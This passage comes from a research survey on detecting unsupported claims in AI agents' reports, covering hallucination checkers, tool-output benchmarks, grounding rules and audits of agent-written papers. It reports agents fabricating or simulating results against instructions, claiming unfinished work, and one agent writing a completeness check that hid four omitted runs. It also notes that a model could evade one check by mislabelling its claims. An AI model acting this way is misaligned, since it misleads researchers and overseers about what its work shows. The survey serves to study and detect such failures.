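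| Method | Evidence it reads | Output | When a claim or answer passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore estimator | retrieved Wikipedia passages | share of facts supported | "True" is more probable than "False" | at least one model call per fact |
| RAGAS faithfulness | the retrieved passages | share of claims supported | the model answers "yes" | two model calls per answer |
| AlignScore | chunks of about 350 tokens | score from 0 to 1 | above 0.5 in the *MiniCheck* tests | $0.20 for 13,000 claims |
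| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | one document at a time | score from 0 to 1 | above 0.5 | $0.24 for 13,000 claims |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | one document at a time | yes or no | the model answers "yes" | $107 for 13,000 claims |
| FACTS Grounding | a document of up to 32,000 tokens | verdict on the whole response | the judges find full support | several large models read each document |

The dollar figures date from 2024. Hobbs and Hinson cite a more recent comparison between a panel of ten small open-weight judges and one frontier model. The panel cost roughly one sixty-fourth as much, and its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower.

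### Accuracy on documents that people have labelled

*RAGTruth* (2024) introduced a collection of nearly 18,000 model-written responses in which annotators marked the unsupported words. According to *LUMINA* (2025), six language models wrote the responses for three tasks, which were answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. LLM-AggreFact, the test used in *MiniCheck*, combines human-labelled claims from eleven datasets, up from ten originally, and includes RAGTruth. The SciHal task, introduced in 2025, uses claims from a scientific research assistant. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues describe the task and their own entry in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (2025).

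| Test | Size | Metric | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, average of 11 datasets | 29,320 claims | balanced accuracy | 79.5% |
| RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact | 16,371 claims | balanced accuracy | 90.5% |
| ExpertQA part of LLM-AggreFact | 3,702 claims | balanced accuracy | 60.6% |
| SciHal, three labels | 1,000 claims, half of them scored | weighted F1 | 0.60 |
| SciHal, eight labels | 1,000 claims, half of them scored | weighted F1 | 0.50 (second place) |

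The LLM-AggreFact results are from November 2026. For the two single datasets, the table gives the best score among Hobbs and Hinson's system and the six systems with the highest published averages.

Progress on LLM-AggreFact has been slow. On its ten original datasets, the leading published model, nimble-v4-max, averages about 78.4%, only three points above GPT-4's 2024 result. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and the best of the current leading models scores 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

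Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, averages 79.51%, just ahead of nimble-v4-max at 79.45%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so the rankings at the top mean little. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore and keep its code private, but they have released its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score.

Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to how many rejections are false alarms, since this depends on how common errors are. GauntletScore has a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on RAGTruth, catching 90.8% of the unsupported claims and accepting 84.9% of the supported ones. But only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims are unsupported, so it correctly rejects about 1,150 claims and wrongly rejects about 2,280. About two out of three rejections are false alarms, so a scientist reviewing them would spend most of that time on supported claims.

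Numerical claims are hard to check even against documents. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the full test, this rule rejected 107 supported claims (about 0.47% of all supported claims) and 29 unsupported ones (about 0.45% of all unsupported claims), so any gain is hard to see.

### Numeric errors in SciHal

SciHal is closer to an agent's report, because its claims come from a system that answers research questions. The organisers collected more than 50,000 user queries and kept 500 from five fields, including engineering and medicine. For each question, the system retrieved 20 scientific abstracts and wrote an answer, and the organisers extracted claims from it. A language model then altered 75% of the claims to create a balanced mix of errors.

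One version of the task asks whether the references support a claim, contradict it or leave it unverifiable. The other divides claims into eight categories:

- entailment
- unrelated and unverifiable
- related but unverifiable
- misrepresentation
- missing information
- numeric error
- entity error
- opposite meaning

The score is weighted F1. Each label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and the final score averages these values, weighted by how often each label occurs. Schopf and colleagues won the three-label task against eight other teams by taking a majority vote among three small fine-tuned models. They scored 0.60, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1, which were only prompted. Splitting claims, which had not helped in the *MiniCheck* tests either, lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 0.44 because the model rejected whole claims over minor details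 that annotators had tolerated.

The test was unusually hard because it contained only claims on which a human expert and a language model had initially disagreed, and Schopf and colleagues found nearly identical cases with different labels. An easier selection would probably have given higher scores. The 0.50 score on the eight-label task is an average over all the labels, so it doesn't show how many numeric errors the model found. The references were prose abstracts, and checking a number against an abstract is a different task from finding it in a table of predictions.

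### What changes when the evidence is a tool output

All of these tests use either documents or a mix of documents and structured data as evidence. Their scores don't measure accuracy on a trace, because tool outputs differ from documents in several ways.

**Tool outputs use keys instead of sentences.** Suppose a geometry optimisation returns `{"mol": "B", "converged": true, "n_imag": 1}` and the agent writes, "The optimised structure of B is a stable minimum." The claim is wrong because `n_imag` is the number of imaginary vibrational frequencies, and a value of 1 means that the structure is a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass. The word "converged" seems to support the claim, so to catch the error the checker has to decode `n_imag` and know the chemistry.

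A screening run may return 5,000 records that differ only in the compound's name and a few digits, so a search for similar wording can't easily find the right one. Accepting a claim because a single record supports it also becomes risky. If a checker wrongly accepts a false claim against an irrelevant record 1% of the time, and these errors are independent, the chance that it accepts the claim at least once in 300 such records is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Showing the checker only the records for the compound in question avoids most of these problems, but requires a reliable way to link the sentence to the compound.

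Tool outputs are too long to read whole. A quantum-chemistry program can print thousands of lines before it reports whether the calculation converged, so if the checker reads only the beginning, a correct claim about convergence appears unsupported. Splitting the log into chunks is also a problem, because a claim such as "the energy fell at every step" depends on all of them.

A checker needs a table's column names to interpret its values. For example, suppose a table has the header `compound, logS_pred, logS_exp` and the row `B, -4.108, -3.90`, and the agent writes that B has a measured log S of −4.11. That number is in the row, but the header shows that it is a prediction and that the measured value is −3.90. If the header is in the first chunk and B's row is in the ninth, a checker that reads one chunk at a time cannot tell which value was measured. A program can repeat the header with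 every row, but this makes long evidence even longer.

**Splitting can remove a unit or a condition.** Suppose an agent writes, "With the solvent model switched on, the reaction barrier is 18.4 kcal/mol." A splitter might break this into two atomic claims, "the agent used a solvent model" and "the reaction barrier is 18.4 kcal/mol". If the trace contains a gas-phase run with a barrier of 18.4 kcal/mol and a solvent run with a barrier of 21.0 kcal/mol, it supports both claims even though the original sentence is false. If the splitter also drops the unit, leaving "the barrier is 18.4", an unrelated value of 18.4 kJ/mol could also count as support.

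RAG researchers partly address the problem of claims that depend on surrounding text through decontextualisation, in which a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven datasets, but no checker became more accurate on average. The researchers still expect the step to matter for retrieval and for more complex answers. For claims about an agent's trace, the rewritten claim would need to include the run, method and unit, which a model trained to resolve pronouns may not add.

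### A direct test on tool outputs

Few studies have tested these checkers on tool outputs. The most direct evidence comes from *ToolHACE*, for which Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) compiled 48,741 examples of answers that language models wrote after calling a tool. The tool outputs are mostly JSON from general-purpose services such as stock data and colour conversion, and none of the results concern scientific software specifically.

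The researchers produced many of the errors by editing. To create a wrong value, they changed the tool's output and left the answer as it was. They also added unsupported sentences, and offers to do things the agent had no tool for. For other examples, small models wrote answers in their own words and language models labelled the mistakes. Ten annotators reviewed a sample of 500 examples and agreed with 96% of the wrong-value labels.

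The table shows F1 for locating the faulty words, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Checker | Trained on | Wrong values | Unsupported additions | Offers with no matching tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | RAGTruth | 10.7 | 55.2 | 66.8 |
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 59.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | prompt only | 51.0 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
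| Kimi 2.6 | prompt only | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |

The checkers trained on documents are worst at detecting wrong values, the errors that matter most in a report full of numbers. They are much better at detecting added sentences, which look similar whether the evidence is a passage or a JSON record.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A checker gets credit only if the text that both it and the label mark makes up at least 75% of the text that either marks. If the label covers "−3.21" and the checker marks "log S −3.21", the overlap is 5 characters out of 11, or 45%, which counts as a miss. A more lenient score measures only whether the checker flags the answer as faulty. On that score, the Qwen model trained on RAGTruth reaches 70.5 for wrong values, so it often detects an error without marking the exact words. Training on ToolHACE raises this to 92.8. For ModernBERT-large, the figure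 rises from 42.1 to 90.4, so scoring alone can't explain the gap.

The high scores after training on ToolHACE should also be interpreted with caution. The training and test examples went through the same editing process, and a model can learn to recognise traces of the editing. Ivanov and colleagues found that in 99% of the offers with no matching tool, the answer ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", which revealed the label. They removed this clue, but similar ones may remain.

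ToolHACE plants wrong values by changing the tool's output, which also limits what the test can show. The change usually removes the answer's number from the evidence, so simply checking whether the number appears there would catch many of these errors. A misattributed value, like the 0.41 in the invented solubility report, is harder to catch. A good score on ToolHACE's wrong values therefore doesn't show that a checker can tell which result a number came from.

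Long outputs were also a problem for the researchers. The language models that labelled the natural answers were given only the first 2,500 characters of each tool output, so a correct statement based on later text would have looked like an error.

Among 2,155 unedited faulty answers from the small models, 14% contradicted a value in the tool output and 33% left out information the user needed. The faithfulness formula cannot detect omissions, because it counts only the claims an answer makes. An agent that reports a successful run and leaves out two failed ones can still score 1 for faithfulness.

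*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) presents HaluCheck, a newer benchmark that covers more of an agent's work. It has 42,980 pairs in English and Chinese, some drawn from real agent runs. Those pairs include the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, so a checker can look for invented premises in the plan and made-up arguments in tool calls, as well as errors in the final answer.

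## Controlled experiments on agent traces

In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets up the test so that a program can identify unsupported claims without anyone having to label real reports first. The simplest way is to plant the errors, as in ToolHACE. Other designs let the model make its own mistakes and use a fixed rule to find them.

### Six kinds of planted error

Basu tested NabaOS, his receipt system, on his own benchmark, NyayaVerifyBench. It contains 1,800 simulated scenarios, each with a user's request, some tool outputs, an agent's response and notes on which output supports each claim. He planted an error in 1,200 of the responses, 200 for each of six types of error, and left the other 600 clean. The scenarios are split equally between English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish.

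| Planted error | What Basu did to the response | NabaOS | Trained classifier | Asking twice | Pattern rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | cited a call that never ran | 94.2% | 65% | 38% | 20% |
| False absence | wrote "no results found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Wrong fact | changed a value such as a name or price | 89.1% | 68% | 41% | 30% |
| Wrong count | changed "3 emails" to "5 emails" | 87.6% | 71% | 52% | 45% |
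| Inference as fact | stated an inference as if a tool had returned it | 82.3% | 72% | 55% | 15% |
| Fabricated source | cited a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% | 48% | 12% |

Each percentage is the share of planted errors that a method detected. The classifier uses features of the response, such as how densely it refers to tools. "Asking twice" means sending the model the same request again and flagging claims that differ between its two answers. The pattern rules check for signs such as mismatched numbers.

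NabaOS also had the fewest false alarms, flagging 4% of the clean responses, compared with 8% for the pattern rules, 10% for the classifier and 12% for asking twice. A fourth baseline, which compares the wording of each claim with the tool output, most resembles the methods used in retrieval-augmented generation. It detected 52% of the errors. It also flagged 18% of the clean responses, because correct paraphrases often looked like mismatches.

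The comparison's design favours NabaOS. Basu created both the check and the benchmark. Several of the planted errors are ones that receipts expose, and the other methods have no receipts to consult. An invented tool call, for example, has no receipt.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which agrees with his results by language, but the six rates in the table average 87%. For the pattern rules, the overall figure is 35% and the average is 24.5%. Each type has 200 cases, so every rate should be a multiple of half a percentage point, but none of the six NabaOS rates is. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but Basu doesn't describe any repeats. The rates are best treated as approximate.

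### Why a simple count comparison misses errors

NabaOS missed about 25 of the 200 wrong counts, probably because of errors before it compared the numbers. It first has to find the number in the response, recognise it as a count of results and pair it with the right receipt. After that, a program can't fail to detect the difference between a 5 in the response and a 3 in the receipt.

Basu doesn't directly explain the missed counts. The only relevant causes he names are that Chinese groups large numbers in ten thousands, which the program can misread, and that some scenarios mix Hindi with English. He doesn't break down count errors by language, so it isn't clear how much this explains. Language is unlikely to explain the about 12 fabricated tool calls that also went undetected, because an invented identifier looks the same in any language.

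The gap in the count results could also be due to missing source labels. The model left them out of 8% to 15% of responses, which is about the size of the gap. This is only a guess, though, because Basu says that count checks work without labels.

Chemistry reports would make the pairing harder. Suppose a database search returns 12 molecules and the agent writes that "three candidates dissolve well". The receipt records 12 results, but the 3 may be correct because it refers to a filtered subset. A program that compares every number with the result count would raise a false alarm here. If it skips numbers that might refer to subsets, it will miss some wrong counts.

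### False absences and inferences presented as facts

A false claim of absence is easy to catch when the receipt shows results, but harder to catch when the search itself was wrong. If an agent misspells a compound's name, the supplier database returns nothing and the agent reports that no supplier sells it. The claim passes the check because the receipt shows zero results.

Inferences presented as facts are hard to catch for a different reason, since the numbers may all be right. In one of Basu's examples, an agent states that Alice is worried about a deadline, as if this were written in her emails. A chemistry agent might similarly write, "The docking run showed that A inhibits the enzyme." The run returned a binding energy of −8.43 kcal/mol but no evidence of inhibition, and a check that only looks up numbers would miss the error.

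NabaOS relies partly on the model's own labels to catch such sentences, so a model could evade much of this check by labelling every claim as direct tool output.

NabaOS also assigns trust levels to claims. Claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and claims marked "Ungrounded", which had no tool evidence, were correct 71.2% of the time.

### What a detection rate leaves out

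Planting errors measures a check's sensitivity, the share of known faults it finds. It can't measure how often agents make those errors, because the researcher chooses how many to plant. In NyayaVerifyBench, two-thirds of the responses are faulty and the six types of fault are equally common. Basu, who created the benchmark, calls it a necessary first step and warns that real errors may be subtler and distributed differently.

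As with the document checkers, the share of flags that are false depends on how common errors are. Overall, NabaOS detects 91% of faulty responses and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. In the benchmark, it would therefore flag about 1,092 faulty responses and 24 clean ones, so only 2% of the flags would be false. If only 5% of real responses contained such an error, it would flag about 46 of the 50 faulty responses in every 1,000 and 38 of the 950 clean ones. Almost half of the flags would then be false.

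### A rule about the names in an answer

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for writing rules about agent traces. It is based on temporal logic, which describes the order of events, so it can express a requirement such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". One of their rules concerns the final answer:

κ_ground ≡ ∀e ∈ ent(a), e ∈ out(τ)

Here a is the answer and τ is the trace. The set ent(a) contains the identifiers, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) contains those in the tool outputs. An answer passes only if every item in ent(a) is also in out(τ). This checks only that each item is present, so it would accept the standard deviation of 0.41 that the agent in the solubility example gave to the wrong molecule.

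The version used in the experiment is narrower. It extracts file paths, function signatures and the names of functions, classes and variables, but no numbers. As evidence, it accepts only files the agent opened, so a path that appeared in a folder listing doesn't count. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the rule would check a numerical report.

Three models answered questions about where a function or class is defined in a Python repository. There were ten questions for each of 16 repositories, and the models could list folders and read files. Each model was run on every question twice under each of two prompts, which produced 1,917 valid traces.

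The default prompt told the model to explore the folders, read the source code and not rely on memory. The strict prompt allowed only facts from files the model had opened during the session and required every name in the answer to come from one of those files. If the model couldn't find the answer, it had to say it didn't know.

| Prompt | Model | Grounded and correct | Grounded but incorrect | Ungrounded but correct | Ungrounded and incorrect |
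|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| default | Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| default | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| strict | Qwen3.5-9B | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| strict | Gemma-4-31B | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |
| strict | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |

The share of answers that were both correct and grounded never exceeded 4.1%. The smallest model's answers often passed the rule but were wrong, typically because it opened a file and named it when the function was elsewhere. The two larger models gave many more correct answers, but almost none of them passed the rule.

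Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the larger models were recalling well-known libraries from training. That may be true of some answers, but the rule would also reject a correct path that the agent had seen only in a folder listing, or a correct path followed by one unsupported name. One long answer failed although 53 of its 76 names had support. Similarly, a chemistry report with 76 numbers, each with an independent 98% chance of matching the trace, would pass only 22% of the time.

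The evidence for recall is also hard to interpret. The main text reports that correctness under the default prompt fell from 52% to 24% as repositories became less popular, but a table in the appendix shows the opposite. The main text is probably right, because the 52% group contains 300 traces, the number five repositories would produce, and the repository list has five in the most popular group. Even so, the popular repositories may differ from the others in size and complexity, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge.

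### Why refusals pass

"I don't know" contains no file path or function name, so ent(a) is empty. A statement about every member of an empty set is true because no member can make it false. The rule therefore accepts every refusal of this kind.

Refusals account for much of the apparent improvement under the strict prompt. They made up 91.7% of passing answers for Qwen3.5-397B, or 11 of 12, and 71.4% for Gemma, or about 30 of 42. The smallest model refused less, and refusals made up 16% of its passing answers.

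The strict prompt led Qwen3.5-397B to read about seven more files per question, and its share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points. The grounding rate barely reflects this improvement, because most of the additional correct answers still failed the rule.

A refusal may be the right response when the evidence is missing, but it should have its own category in the results. The rule would also accept a vague claim such as "The results strongly support the hypothesis", whatever the tools returned, because it contains no name or number to look up.

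### Does an LLM judge require what the rule requires?

Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave the judge the question, the trace and the answer, and had it assess whether the trace supported every factual claim. They collected five verdicts on each answer and used the majority.

The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. They gave the same verdict on 77.6%. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule as "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for grounding. If so, every answer the judge accepts should also pass the rule.

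Their own figures contradict this. Let x be the percentage of answers that both accept. The rule alone then accepts 20.9 − x, and the judge alone accepts 6.4 − x. Together, these make up the 22.4% of answers on which they disagree:

(20.9 − x) + (6.4 − x) = 22.4

27.3 − 2x = 22.4

x = 2.45

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 2.45% | 18.45% | 20.9% |
| Rule rejects | 3.95% | 75.15% | 79.1% |
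| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

The judge accepts 6.4% of answers, but 62% of those (3.95% of all answers) fail the rule. If passing the rule were necessary for the judge to accept an answer, all of the accepted answers would pass it, and the judge and the rule would agree on 85.5% of answers.

The results for Qwen3.5-397B under the default prompt show the same thing more directly. None of its answers passed the rule, and the judge agreed with the rule on 97.8% of them. The judge must therefore have accepted the other 2.2%, about seven answers.

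The high overall agreement comes mostly from answers that both the judge and the rule reject. Cohen's kappa is only 0.09. Of the answers the judge accepts, 38% pass the rule, compared with 20% of those it rejects, so the two verdicts are only weakly related.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of evidence. The judge's instructions allow support from any tool result, including a folder listing, while the rule counts only opened files. The comparison includes no human labels for grounding, so it is unclear which verdict is more accurate.

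### Replaying 33 unsupported claims

A model can also skip a tool call that would have settled the question. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect wrong or skipped calls from the model's internal activations. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) uses only the visible evidence and the final claim, then tests what makes the model change its answer.

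The tasks use small artificial tables. The model must determine whether exactly one of five candidates meets the stated conditions, but one value that could change the answer is missing. The prompt defines a missing value as "unknown, not false", gives its location and allows one tool call to retrieve it.

In an invented chemistry version of the test, the agent has to find the only molecule that is soluble, non-mutagenic and in stock. Molecule A meets all three conditions. Molecule B is soluble and in stock, but the table has no mutagenicity result for it. A is the answer only if B is mutagenic, because otherwise both qualify. An agent that answers "A" without looking up the missing result has made an unsupported claim, even if B turns out to be mutagenic.

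A program can detect this without access to the true value. It tries every permitted value in the empty cell and computes the correct answer for each. If the answers differ, the missing value is necessary, and a definite answer given without it is unsupported.

Bronder ran Qwen3-32B on 256 prompts, twice each. Across the 512 runs, the model called the tool in 469 and made an unsupported claim in 33 (6.4%). Those 33 runs came from 31 prompts, 29 of which produced an unsupported claim in only one of their two runs. Running each prompt only once would therefore have missed many of the failures.

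In one trace, the model first wrote that the missing value could mean a second candidate qualified. It then left that candidate out because it couldn't confirm the value as "YES", despite an instruction in the prompt not to treat unknown as false. A chemistry agent would make the same mistake if it found no mutagenicity data for a molecule and reported the molecule as non-mutagenic.

Bronder then restored each of the 33 conversations to the point just after the unsupported claim and continued it in three ways. Each time, he supplied a tool response of the same format and length, in which only a one-character code differed:

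- When the code showed that the claim was wrong, the model withdrew it in all 33 cases.
- When the code supported the claim, the model kept it in all 33 cases.
- When the code gave no information, the model changed none of the 33 claims.

The model might have learned to withdraw its answer whenever it saw a particular letter. To guard against this, Bronder changed the meanings of the letters A, B and C from prompt to prompt and included the current meanings in each prompt. The results were the same whichever letter meant contrary evidence. Two smaller experiments had shown the same pattern, with 4 of 4 and 14 of 14 claims withdrawn after contrary evidence and none after an uninformative response.

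The model corrected itself in all 33 runs, but this result is compatible with a true correction rate as low as about 91%. If the true rate were p, the chance of 33 successes in a row would be p³³, which is 5% when p is 0.913. The bound would be slightly lower if runs of the same prompt tend to behave alike.

Giving the model another turn was not enough to repair these claims, because it also needed the missing value. Bronder didn't test challenging the model without giving it new evidence, so the result doesn't settle whether asking "Are you sure?" would help.

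### Fetching evidence only when a claim needs it

In a separate experiment, Bronder connected the detection rule to a program that fetched the missing value whenever the rule flagged an unsupported claim. On 64 tasks with a missing value, the model made 21 unsupported claims, ten wrong and 11 right by luck. Once it had the missing values, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. This raised the number of correct answers from 54 to 64 and required 21 additional tool calls.

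Comparing the answers with a key would have found the 10 errors but missed the 11 lucky guesses. This matters in research because a lucky guess gives no reason to trust the agent's next answer.

The experiment doesn't show how often the program would fetch evidence unnecessarily. Thirty-two control tasks already contained all the necessary information, but in 30 of them Bronder deliberately added redundant evidence to test whether it would change a correct answer, which it didn't. An ordinary workload would better show how often the rule triggers unnecessarily.

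The failure also depends on the model and its settings. Gemma 4 called the tool in all 512 runs and made no unsupported claims, so there was nothing to replay and its repair rate is undefined, not zero. Gemma ran with sampling settings chosen for Qwen, and the prompt format also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Bronder's raw data were still in a private repository when he wrote the paper, which limits what others can verify.

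### Adapting the designs to scientific tools

None of these experiments used chemistry, biology or materials software. The planted errors involved everyday tasks such as searching email, the grounding experiment's questions were about source code, and the replay study used artificial tables.

A chemistry version of the planted-error test should include misattributed values, such as a standard deviation assigned to the wrong molecule, a gas-phase barrier reported as the solvated one, or a correct number with the wrong unit. The test would then measure how many errors a provenance check catches that a presence check misses.

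The replay design suits screening tasks, where a few stated conditions determine which molecules go forward. A researcher could remove one test result, see whether the agent looks it up, and use Bronder's method to identify unsupported choices. The method is harder to apply to a claim such as "A is a promising drug candidate", because someone must define "promising" before a program can determine whether a missing value would change the answer.

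## Human-labelled numbers in agent-written papers

To learn which mistakes agents make on their own, people have to check the numbers in agents' papers against the agents' files and record what they find, because planted errors can't show this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this in October 2026 to learn whether an unsupported number is usually invented or is a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment.

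### Earlier evidence of invented results

The first evaluations of research agents suggested that the agents make up results. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested a system that proposes ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, with GPT-4o as its language model. Five of the system's twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and several of its manuscripts contained made-up numerical results.

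*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) ran the coding agent Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten machine-learning tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. This often began when a program crashed or a dependency was missing. The agent then simulated results to fill the gap, even when its instructions prohibited fabrication.

The abstract's figure of 80% comes from eight cases out of ten, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 97%. An LLM judge also did the counting. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, no earlier study had measured how many unsupported numbers were invented and how many were misattributed.

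### Fifteen open problems and an integrity audit

That measurement needs papers whose underlying files are public. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides such papers through a benchmark of 15 open research problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. In one problem, the agent must calibrate the uncertainty estimates of a neural network that predicts molecular energies. For each problem, the agent receives the original paper with its code and data, runs new experiments and submits a follow-up paper with its own code and logs. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

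An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each submission four times against about 18 integrity criteria. The agents had the requirements in advance, including the rule that numbers in the paper must trace to a log entry, but only 21 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the other six agents' submissions passed.

The pass mark is strict because one failed criterion fails the whole submission. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria would pass only 40% of the time. If submissions needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 would pass instead of 21, but the same six agents would still have no passing submissions.

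Lee and colleagues sorted the problems in the 114 failing submissions into overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. The agent presented hard-coded results as computed ones in only two submissions.

An agent can miss unfinished work when it checks for completeness against the wrong list. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list of experiments from that script instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete despite the four omissions.

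Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the judge's verdicts by criterion. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria that checked whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those that checked whether numbers traced to recorded outputs, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

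These verdicts still come from a language model. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with scientists, who read papers by three of the agents, and the judge agreed with them on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal. But they asked the scientists about goals, weaknesses and quality, not whether the numbers could be traced to the logs, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether the integrity verdicts are accurate.

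### What the annotators found

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 submissions, one of which had no checkable numbers. For each number, the annotators saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's result files. They could also open other files, but they did not see the automatic checker's verdicts.

The researchers worked out their labelling rules on a development sample. They then froze the rules and drew a held-out sample from submissions they had not used before.

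| Label | Meaning | Development | Held-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | a result file gives this value for the quantity described | 112 | 46 | 158 |
| Wrong source | the value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| Not found | no available file supports the value | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Not a claim | the number is a setting or an extraction error | 33 | 12 | 45 |

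Without the settings and extraction errors, 211 numbers remain. Of these, 53 are unsupported, and 47 of the 53 (89%) have the label "wrong source".

The researchers deliberately oversampled numbers that the checker had certified, so they weighted each label by how many numbers it stood for. If a paper had 100 uncertified numbers and the annotators labelled ten, each label counted ten times. The weighting lowered the wrong-source share to 81%. The researchers give no interval for that figure. A simple binomial interval around the unweighted 47 of 53 runs from about 77% to 96%, and would be wider if it allowed for similarities between numbers from the same paper.

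The wrong-source numbers follow a few patterns:

| Reported in the paper | What the matching entry is |
|---|---|
| an error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | a standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | the baseline's fidelity, 0.99920 |
| a mean error over three seeds | the error for a single seed, or a different kind of error |
| an error of 0.144 for a control | an error of 0.1437 from another arm of the experiment |
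| an overhead multiplier of 1.57 | a log line saying that one step took 1.57 seconds |

The last row shows a weakness in the 81% figure. The overhead multiplier almost certainly didn't come from a timer, so the match is probably a coincidence, and nobody knows where the agent got the number.

Such coincidences are common because the result files are so large. The researchers added seven to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported numbers and still found 87% of the resulting wrong values somewhere in the files. So if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, we would expect about 46 of them to appear in the files by chance. An annotator who found only an unrelated match could have labelled those invented numbers "wrong source" too.

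The count of 47 alone therefore can't rule out invention. The matching entries are better evidence, because a baseline's fidelity is a believable source for a misreported fidelity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches came from unrelated lines, but they don't give a count for each pattern. The true share of misattributed numbers is probably somewhat below 81%.

A "not found" label doesn't prove that the agent invented the number either. Some of these six numbers come from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving the result.

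The labels also depend on two annotators, both members of the research team. The second labelled 48 of the held-out numbers while the first was in the room, though the first did not comment on them. The four rule-breaking labels that the first annotator revised were found in a consistency review done with an AI assistant. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases, which suggests that the revisions were right. However, the kappa calculated after the revisions no longer measures fully independent agreement.

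When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers from the development sample without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". Some numbers labelled traceable in that sample may therefore be misattributed.

### Whether other agents make the same errors

All of these labels come from one benchmark. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, covers a wider range of papers, but the checking was done by an agent, Claude Code, instead of people. It examined 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results, from 144 agent-written papers, and ran the papers' code when reading it was not enough. It classed 21.2% of the claims as fabricated and half as verified, and could not decide on the rest.

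"Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between a paper and its code. Of the 1,479 claims in this class, 1,174 described an experimental procedure that the code did not carry out. The most common reason, in 45% of those cases, was that simulated or hard-coded values had replaced part of the experiment, which is much closer to invention than misplacing a standard deviation.

In another 206 cases, the reported result itself was wrong, and 86% of these conflicted with logs or other saved files. A conflict with the log shows that the number is wrong but not whether it came from another run, so we can't use these cases to determine how common misattribution is.

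The rate also varied by source, from 0.4% of claims for the 2026 research system FARS to 53.6% for the worst group of papers. The ratio of invented to misattributed numbers probably depends on which agents wrote the papers, so the finding from the 18 submissions may not apply to other agents.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 claims that Claude Code flagged as fabricated in 30 of the papers, a precision of 98.6%. They reviewed only flagged claims, so its recall is unknown. In the same papers, the experts confirmed 270 fabrications flagged by Codex, another coding agent, and rejected 67. If the two agents extracted similar claims, Claude Code missed at least 47% of the fabrications, and the true rate could be well above 21.2%.

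### How the checker scores a source

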